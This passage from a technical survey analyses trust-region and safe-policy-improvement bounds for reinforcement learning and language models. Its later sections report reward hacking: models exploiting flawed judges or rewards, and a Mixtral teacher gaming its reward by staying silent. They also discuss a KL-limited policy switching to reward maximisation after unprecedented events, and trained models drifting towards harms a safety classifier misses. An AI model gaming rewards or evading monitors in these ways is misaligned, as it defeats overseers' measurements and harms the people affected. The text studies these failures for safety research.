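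*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that PPO's largest ratio can go far outside the clipping range during training. PPO with a single pass over each batch stayed inside the range, as did a plain policy gradient method. The paper reports no strong correspondence between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy, but large benefits from better value estimates. As in the earlier experiments with fixed mixing weights, small steps seem to account for much of the stability.

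### Why long responses weaken the bound

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words). The state, or context, is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward usually comes once, at the end. In this section it lies between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. Often only the complete response shows whether the answer is right, so later tokens should not count for less, and the discount factor is 1.

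The theorem's penalty contains 1/(1−γ)², which is then infinite. *Fibration Policy Optimization* proves that the region in which TRPO's guarantee holds shrinks to the old policy alone. But a response has a finite length T, and one can derive a bound that depends on T instead:

1. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token probabilities in any context. If one links their random choices, the models have written different texts before token t with probability at most (t−1)D.
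2. The old model's average advantage is zero in every context. The new model's can therefore be at most 2D above or below zero.
3. The surrogate objective uses the old model's contexts instead of the new one's. At token t, this causes an error of at most 2 × 2D × (t−1)D.
4. Adding up the errors for all T tokens gives 2T(T−1)D².

An error requires two disagreements, as in the trust-region theorem. The number of pairs of positions where they can occur grows with the square of the sequence length and is about 8.4 million for 4,096 tokens.

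Let k be the largest KL divergence between the two models at any token. By Pinsker's inequality, D² is at most k/2, so the error is at most T(T−1)k. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with T = 4,096 tokens and k = 0.0001. The two models are nearly identical at every token, but the error bound is 1,677.

### Tighter bounds

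Part of this looseness is easy to remove. In the example, (t−1)D exceeds 1 after about 142 tokens, although a total variation distance can be at most 1. Capping (t−1)D at 1 lowers the bound to 114.

Because KL divergences add up along a text, Li and colleagues improve the bound further by summing them before converting to total variation distance. That distance is then at most √((t−1)k/2), which grows with the square root of the position instead of in proportion to it. The resulting Pinsker-Marginal bound is about (4/3) T^1.5 k.

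Their Mixed bound is 2T√(k · k_seq), where k_seq is the KL divergence between the models' whole responses. It works well when the models differ on only a few tokens. An Adaptive bound replaces the largest distance at each position with the average distance there, so it also works well when the differences are uneven.

The table gives the values for 4,096 tokens, k = 0.0001 and k_seq = 0.01. The last column also assumes measured total variation distances of 0.005 for the worst token and 0.05 for whole responses.

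| Bound | Growth with length | From KL divergence alone | With measured total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, capped | T, for long responses | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive | Depends on the data | At most 35.0 | At most 24.7 |

Even the best entry here is vacuous, although Li and colleagues call their guarantees the first non-vacuous ones for long responses. If the distance between whole responses is 0.05, the average reward can change by at most 0.05 in either direction, which is a much tighter bound than an error of at most 4.1.

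The bounds do fall below 1 if the models are close enough or the responses short enough:

| Bound | Largest k at 4,096 tokens | Longest response at k = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.00000006 | 100 tokens |
| Pinsker-Marginal | 0.0000029 | 383 tokens |

At k = 0.0001 and 4,096 tokens, the Mixed bound can stay below 1 only if k_seq is below about 0.00015. On average, fewer than two tokens per response could then differ by the maximum amount.

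The guarantee requires the estimated gain to exceed the error, so an error below 1 is still not enough. For an update that should raise the success rate by one percentage point, the Pinsker-Marginal bound requires k to be below about 0.00000003.

### Why equal weights do not give equal models

Lowering the learning rate can't bring the divergence down to any desired level, because the model that writes the responses and the model in training already differ before the first update, even if their weights are the same.

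Most projects use one program to generate text quickly and another to calculate gradients. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The two programs add numbers in different orders and often store them at different precision, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these differences compound over a long response.

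Mixture-of-experts models can magnify a rounding error. They send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts they select. Li and colleagues describe a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. Many systems also generate text with weights that are several updates old while training continues.

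This mismatch undermines the argument for guaranteed improvement. The lower bound on the gain is zero when the new policy equals the one that collected the data, so in theory an update can always avoid a loss by leaving the policy unchanged. Here the training program may be unable to represent the policy that collected the data, and no learning rate can bring its distance from that policy below a certain minimum. The bound also applies to the new model as the training program calculates it, but users receive text from the generating program.

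Clipping can make the problem worse. Suppose a rounding error leads the training program to assign a token 900 times the probability that the generating program assigned it, and the response scored badly. PPO does not clip in this case, because it should normally reduce the probability of a bad action that has become more likely. The gradient is therefore huge.

### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues propose to leave out any response on which the two models differ too much:

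1. Store the token probabilities when generating each response.
2. Calculate the same probabilities in the training program, and the KL divergence at every token.
3. If the largest divergence in a response exceeds a threshold, exclude the whole response from the update.
4. Update the model with the remaining responses, dividing by the size of the full batch.

Excluding only the offending tokens would not restore the guarantee, because the bound depends on how far apart the models are, not on which tokens enter the calculation. The same objection applies to excluding whole responses, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The bound requires the divergence to be below the threshold in every context the model could reach, so the rule excludes something only when the bound does not apply.

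They therefore see masking as a way to detect violations and to keep unreliable responses from distorting the gradient. They recommend monitoring whether the rule accepts more than 70% of responses, but a single rejection is enough to show that the condition fails. The rule also checks the model from before the gradient step, not the one the step produces.

They offer another guarantee that doesn't need this condition. It starts with the estimated gain and subtracts the share of rejected responses, the distance between whole responses, and an allowance for error on the accepted responses. But this guarantee can never certify an improvement, because the result is always zero or less. The reward from accepted responses cannot rise by more than the distance between whole responses, so the estimated gain cannot exceed that distance plus the error allowance.

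The rule also favours short responses. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, the rule accepts about 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens but only 19% of those with 16,384. Variants that use an average over the response largely avoid this, but they have weaker guarantees.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With PPO's clipping, the gap between the two programs grew and scores fell. With masking, the gap stayed bounded and scores on a mathematics competition improved. Masking worked with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average. When the limits were doubled, each failed when used alone, but they worked when combined. The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the divergence used in the table of bounds. At that limit, the Pinsker-Marginal bound for 4,096 tokens is about 2,600, so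 the theory does not explain why training was stable.

### The case against clipping ratios

Qi and colleagues argue that PPO limits the wrong quantity for language models, the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. A model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely, and an unlikely token's ratio can be large even when its probability has hardly changed.

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Within 0.8 to 1.2? | Probability moved |
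|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | No | 0.0099 |
| From 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 |

PPO clips the first change but not the second, even though the second moves 19 times as much probability. The total variation distance is half the average of |r − 1| over all tokens, and PPO in effect estimates it from the one token it sampled.

Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), blocks an update to a token if the estimated divergence between the new model and the one that generated the text is already above a threshold and the update would move them further apart. Storing the full distribution would take too much memory, so the simplest version estimates the divergence using only the change in the sampled token's probability. Another version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens.

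Both estimates can understate the true distance but never overstate it. If a sampled token keeps a probability of 0.3 while the other 0.7 moves to entirely different tokens, the simple estimate is zero, but the true distance is 0.7. In practice, the 20 most likely tokens covered at least 99.4% of the probability in one training run, and the two versions performed about equally well.

Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the average divergence:

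true gain ≥ estimated gain − 4RS

R is the largest absolute reward, and S is the total variation distance summed over all tokens of a response, averaged over responses. This penalty does not grow with the square of the response length. If R is at most 1, the penalty is below 1 when S is below 0.25. For responses of 16,384 tokens, that means an average distance below about 0.000015 per token.

However, this bound cannot certify an improvement either. The estimated gain is the average of the reward times the sum of (r − 1) over the tokens. The average of |r − 1| is twice the total variation distance, so the estimated gain is at most 2RS, which is half the penalty. The bound limits how far performance can fall, but it never improves on the limit of 2RS that follows directly from the distance between the models' responses.

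The other bound is the classical one, whose penalty contains the factor T(T−1). It can certify improvements in principle, but if every token reached DPPO's usual threshold of 0.2, the penalty for 16,384 tokens would be about 21 million.

### What makes training unstable

Qi and colleagues' experiments are more informative than their bounds. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate, as the mismatch between the two programs grew. DPPO kept the mismatch low and achieved a nearly perfect score.

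It also matters which policy the distance is measured from. Many open-source programs recalculate the old model's probabilities in the training program and measure from those, which ignores the mismatch between the training and generating programs. When Qi and colleagues changed DPPO to do this, its training collapsed too. Measuring from the generating program's probabilities works better, and skipping the recalculation cuts training compute by about 25%.

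They traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of the updates, those that lowered a sampled token's probability by more than 0.5 in badly scored responses. Blocking only these updates stabilised an otherwise unrestricted method, but blocking only reductions of more than 0.8 did not. They suggest that penalising tokens to which the model assigns high probability may damage what it has learned.

Clipping also slowed learning. The tokens that PPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", which matter for reasoning. Removing the limit for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning much faster.

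In five larger experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores than GRPO, a common variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. GRPO collapsed in one of the five. Most of these runs used a total variation threshold of 0.2, which would still allow a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80. DPPO's advantage therefore probably comes more from allowing larger changes to the probabilities of rare tokens than from limiting changes to those of common ones.

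### Other trust-region methods

In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe many of these methods as combining a choice of which divergence to limit with a choice of how to estimate it from a sampled token. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each combination. The scores are averages over four benchmarks in each subject.

| Method | Limited quantity | Mathematics | Coding |
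|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | Distance of the ratio from 1 | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | Logarithm of the ratio | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | Change in the token's probability | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | Squared distance of the ratio from 1, times the token's old probability | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| Best new combination | Logarithm of the ratio, times the token's old probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

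The three methods that score highest in mathematics all take the token's probability into account, which supports the argument of Qi and colleagues. The choice of limit affects learning, but the higher scores do not come with a guarantee, because the theorem of Cai and colleagues concerns the largest divergence in any state, while their algorithm limits an estimate for each sampled token.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) enforces a limit more directly than clipping. If the new next-token distribution is too far from the old one, it is replaced with the closest distribution within a set KL divergence of the old one, which is then used to calculate the update. Unlike clipping, this preserves the gradient for tokens at the limit. The method usually needs to keep only 5 to 10 tokens per position. It raised success rates over clipping by about 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics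 and 7 to 18 in coding.

However, the limit applies only during training. The model that generates text afterwards does not use the replacement distributions, and it can be further from the old model than the limit allows. Becker and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the model towards the replacements, which reduces this gap but does not guarantee that the model stays within the limit.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* sets separate limits for tokens and whole responses, and optionally for groups of prompts and subject areas. If a whole response drifts too far, the method pulls it back, whereas PPO only stops pushing it further. The paper treats the size of the limit as a setting to tune, because the theoretical value is zero.

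### Stable training and proven improvement

These experiments show that some limits prevent collapse, but the experiments cannot show that every update improved the model. Qi and colleagues tested their larger models every 5 or 10 training steps, with 32 answers to each competition problem. The 2024 competition has 30 problems, so each score is based on 960 answers and has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect an update that lowered the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

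A rising reward is also weak evidence if the reward itself comes from a learned model. In another experiment by Qi and colleagues, DPPO raised such a reward from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450. But scores on AlpacaEval, a separate test of response quality, were lower after step 150. They attribute the lower scores to the model exploiting flaws in the reward.

A direct test of each new model, like the one in high-confidence RLHF, would need no trust region. Hoeffding's inequality, with a failure probability of 5%, requires about 74,000 scored responses from each model to reduce the combined margin of error to one percentage point. This is 18 times the 4,096 responses in one training batch of Qi and colleagues' largest experiments. Testing every update this way would take a lot of computation, but testing only the versions meant for release may be practical.

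## Does guaranteed improvement mean safety?

Papini and colleagues treat monotonic improvement as a form of safety, on the assumption that dangerous policies earn low rewards. The argument has four steps:

1. Every dangerous policy performs below some level c.
2. The first policy performs at c or above.
3. No update lowers performance.
4. Every later policy therefore performs at c or above, so none of them is dangerous.

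The conclusion follows from the premises, but the learning method only guarantees the third step, and only with high probability. The first two are assumptions about the task.

A safe first policy is not enough to guarantee that later policies are safe. A warehouse cart that stays parked harms nobody, but it earns no reward. If a cart that makes deliveries and sometimes hits a worker would earn more, monotonic improvement allows the switch to that policy. The first policy therefore has to be safe and good enough at its task that no dangerous policy can outperform it.

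### Averages and rare disasters

Performance is an average, so a policy can perform well and still have rare disasters. Suppose a policy always earns 10, and a new one earns 11 with probability 0.999 and −400 otherwise. The new policy earns about 10.6 on average, so it counts as an improvement. Over 1,000 runs, it has a 63% chance of earning −400 at least once.

Raising the penalty for the disaster to 1,000 would solve this, because the new policy would then average 9.99 and fail the requirement. But the guarantees depend on R, the largest possible reward or penalty. In Safe Policy Gradient, raising R from 11 to 1,000 makes the smoothness constant 91 times as large and, for the same gradient, the required batch about 8,000 times as large.

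A statistical test can also miss rare disasters. Suppose the disaster gives a return of −2,000, so the new policy averages 8.99 and is worse than the old one. A sample of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no disaster. Every return in the sample is then 11, the measured variation is zero, and a t-test accepts the policy even with δ set to 5%. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the full range of returns, but its margin here is about 110, so it would reject every new policy.

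One response is to guarantee a measure other than the average over all runs, such as the average over the worst 1% of runs. In the first example, this is 10 for the old policy and about −30 for the new one. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a method that balances return against a risk measure of this kind and learns the weight between them during training.

Another reply is to separate danger from reward. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the designer defines one or more costs, such as 1 for each step in an unsafe state, and sets a limit on the expected discounted sum of each. The performance difference identity holds for costs as well as rewards, so it also leads to an upper bound on the new policy's cost:

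new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + penalty for the distance between the policies

Suppose each update considers only policies whose upper bound on cost is within the limit, and picks the one with the best lower bound on reward. If the advantages are exact, reward never falls and cost never exceeds its limit. The first policy must also meet the limit, so that keeping the old policy is always an option.

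These steps would be small when the discount factor is close to 1, so the practical algorithm, CPO, replaces both penalties with a limit ρ on the average KL divergence, as TRPO does. The cost can then exceed its limit by up to

√(2ρ) · γ · E / (1−γ)²

where E is the largest size, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With ρ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and E = 1, this is 1,400. A cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100, so the bound is vacuous.

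In simulated tasks, CPO nevertheless kept costs close to the limit for most of training. Adding a safety margin to the cost helped. The margin was the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. When no update seemed to meet the limit, CPO took a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

The same experiments show how hard it is to express danger as part of the reward. A four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The robot largely ignored this limit when the penalty for leaving the area had a weight of 1, and never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5.

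CPO's limits still apply to averages. But if a run's cost is 1 when a disaster occurs and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of a disaster, which the designer can limit to, say, 1 in 10,000. That limit would exclude the policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 400. Confirming with 95% confidence that a policy meets the limit takes about 30,000 runs without a disaster.

### Rewards that misstate the goal

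The argument also fails if the reward leaves out part of what matters. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far a reward can diverge from its intended outcome. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. A small language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria it marked as met, weighted by importance. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from another company also graded answers to a separate set of questions.

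Both judges' scores on these questions rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A guarantee based on the training judge's score would not have prevented the decline, because that score was still improving.

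The stronger judge can make mistakes too, but Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift its whole curve rather than make it fall while the other rises. Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on satisfying any one of them. With about half left out, the drop on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4.

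Models don't always exploit a flawed reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit one when trained on it directly. Two others exploited it in 80 to 90% of cases at their peak, after preliminary fine-tuning that primed them to do so.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that a flawed reward can still support a guarantee if the new policy stays close enough to a trusted base policy. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

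In the traffic example, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers. A policy that optimises speed alone has self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so the correlation measured on their behaviour is little guide to what happens when self-driving cars do.

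The bound measures distance by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence

χ² = Σ (d′(s,a) − d(s,a))² / d(s,a)

where d and d′ are the shares of discounted time that the base policy and the new policy spend taking each action in each state. It is infinite if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, plus √(1−r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A change of policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

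true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1−r²) · χ²) )

Suppose r is 0.8. If χ² is 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.4, the true gain is at least 0.125. If the policy moves further, to a χ² of 1, and the proxy gain rises to 0.55, the bound falls to −0.06 and no longer guarantees a true improvement.

The bound may not be positive for any available policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues say it does not guarantee that the true reward can rise. At a given distance, the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ². The bound certifies a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 60% of that maximum when r is 0.8, or 95% when r is 0.3. The designer also has to estimate r, which requires some information about the true reward.

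Their experiments trained on the proxy reward minus a penalty for distance. The table gives the true reward at the best strength for each kind of penalty. The last column comes from training on the true reward itself, which is normally impossible.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
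| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy did worse than its base policy without a penalty and better with the χ² penalty, although in pandemic control the improvement was only 11% of what training on the true reward achieved. The usual KL penalty, which compares the policies' actions in each state, didn't help in insulin dosing. Slightly smaller doses look harmless in any one state, but over time they take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

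This protection requires a limit on the distance from a fixed policy, so a trust region around the previous policy is not enough. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of a flawed reward grows exponentially as the penalty for leaving the base policy weakens.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

For language models, the base policy is usually a model trained to imitate human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy kept close to an imitation of trusted people can still behave very differently from those people.

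Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because it has too little data to rule it out. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the people's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. One such program acts like the people until some unprecedented event, and then maximises reward. If it is Δ bits longer than a program that always acts like the people, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of that program's weight, because the two make identical predictions until the event happens. A new policy can therefore switch to maximising reward after the event, and its total KL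 divergence from the imitator will be only about Δ bits, however long it continues. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before remain common.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. The model played a teacher in a conversation and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The trained teachers often learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They used much of the allowed divergence early in the conversation, and after that staying silent added almost nothing to it. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teachers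 and 89% with the 20-nat teachers.

A limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the original does once in 22,000 conversations, even though it averages only 0.04 nats per token over a 256-token conversation. The experiment shows that a limit on total KL divergence can allow obviously bad behaviour. It doesn't confirm the theorem, since Mixtral is not the idealised imitator and the silence was a simple habit rather than a general strategy for maximising reward.

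This does not contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, which uses a stricter distance. If a whole conversation counts as a single action, a policy at 10 nats has a χ² divergence of at least 22,025. With r = 0.8, the bound would subtract about 89 standard deviations from the proxy gain, so it would guarantee nothing. The bound also compares the new policy with the imitator, so it doesn't show that the new policy is as safe as the people the imitator copies.

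Total variation distance is worse for this purpose. With a limit of 0.001, a policy can take a catastrophic action 0.1% of the time even if the trusted policy never takes it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, which are the dangerous ones if the reward is flawed.

One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people's behaviour gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. With high probability, a policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is within the same divergence of the people's actual behaviour. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model.

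### Certificates based on learned scores

A valid certificate can still put a limit on the wrong quantity. In high-confidence RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. Adding 5 to every score the model gives would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so a limit of 0 or −12 on the average score does not correspond to any particular amount of harm.

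Learned models also make mistakes. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognise unsafe text from the internal activations of three language models, with 84 to 91% accuracy on held-out examples. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful responses and never flags harmless ones. If it flags 1% of a model's responses, about 1.1% of all the model's responses are harmful. But if the model was trained against that classifier, it may have shifted towards harms the classifier misses, and the true rate could be much higher.

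People can label the final model's responses instead. If they find nothing harmful in 300 random responses, they can be 95% confident that they would call fewer than 1% of the model's responses harmful. This estimate still relies on their judgement, but the model has not trained against that judgement.

The same gap exists outside language models. The certificate in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) limits the share of unsafe examples in the training data, not the cost of the policy trained on that data. In the paper's experiments, the correlation between that share and the policy's cost was only 0.30, so the paper recommends also testing the policy by running it. *SAFTER* (2026) certifies a simplified model of a four-legged robot against the obstacles in its latest laser scan, so the certificate does not cover hidden obstacles or moving ones that the model omits.

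### A changing world

All the guarantees so far assume that the environment behaves as it did when the learner gathered its data. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its goal is a new policy that, with high probability, does at least as well as the old one in a future episode.

Improvement can't be guaranteed if the world can change arbitrarily, and limiting the speed of change helps less than one might expect. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the absolute changes in an action's transition probabilities add up to at most 0.001 per episode. Performance can change by up to 9.9 per episode, so after about 20 episodes it could be anywhere in its possible range.

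Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, and that the agent's own actions do not cause the changes. Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Use importance weights to estimate how the old and new policies would have done in each past episode.
2. Fit a curve to each series of estimates and extend it to the future episode.
3. Calculate a lower bound for the new policy and an upper bound for the old one.
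4. Switch only if the lower bound is higher than the upper bound.

The old policy needs a forecast too, because a treatment that works today may stop working as the patient changes. Each of the two bounds gets half of the allowed failure probability.

One experiment compared SPIN with a similar method that assumes the world doesn't change, using a simulated recommender system whose users' interests vary with the seasons. The target failure rate was 5%.

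| Speed of change | Failures, constant world assumed | Failures, SPIN | Improvement, constant world assumed | Improvement, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The method that ignores change was least safe when change was slow. Fast change makes the data so noisy that this method usually keeps the old policy, while slow change leaves the data clear enough for it to switch. SPIN slightly exceeded 5% at the higher speeds, which its theorem permits because the confidence level is exact only in the limit of infinitely many episodes. Sudden changes, such as damage to a robot, violate SPIN's assumptions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that also handles changes the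 system itself causes, but it assumes that the way the world changes stays the same.

A policy can also become unsafe when it is used with new people. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe learning algorithms, including CPO, on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their safety limits on these patients often violated them on new ones. A filter that predicts each patient's blood sugar and discourages risky actions increased the time blood sugar stayed in the healthy range by 13 to 14% for CPO and another strong method. The filter works while the policy is in use, when training-time guarantees no longer apply, but it depends on the quality of its predictions.

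Learning a new task can also erase safe behaviour on an old one. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates a range for each parameter of a neural network such that every policy within these ranges avoids the unsafe actions of the original task. After each update, it moves any parameter outside its range back to the edge. This restricts the policy class permanently, but unlike the smoothing conditions, it applies to deterministic policies. The method requires a complete list of unsafe actions and does not cover dangers specific to the new task.

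### An unsafe baseline

Monotonic improvement allows a dangerous first policy to stay dangerous. A delivery cart that injures someone once a year can continue to do so as long as its average reward doesn't fall. It can even injure people more often if the reward for extra deliveries outweighs the penalty for the additional injuries.

Tests that can return "no solution found" have a related problem. After that result, the user may go back to the original model. The test examined only the new model, so the original may exceed the same limit.

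Defenders can reply that current practice is often the right comparison. If a hospital already accepts a doctor's treatment policy, the hospital needs to know whether a new policy would be worse. An operator who needs an absolute standard can first test the baseline against a fixed limit. This is easier than testing a new policy because the baseline's records cover everything it usually does. For example, about 3,000 independent shifts under the baseline without an injury show with 95% confidence that the risk per shift is below 0.1%.

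### Which harms the guarantee covers

The guarantee protects against updates whose harm lowers the measured reward more than their gains raise it. For the warehouse cart, this harm includes more frequent stalls, late deliveries, extra wear and minor collisions, if the reward penalizes them in proportion to the harm they do. A separate limit on injuries can protect against them even when faster deliveries would offset them in the reward, if there are enough runs to estimate how often injuries happen. The protection lasts while the floor, the loads and the people around the cart stay much as they were when the learner gathered its data.
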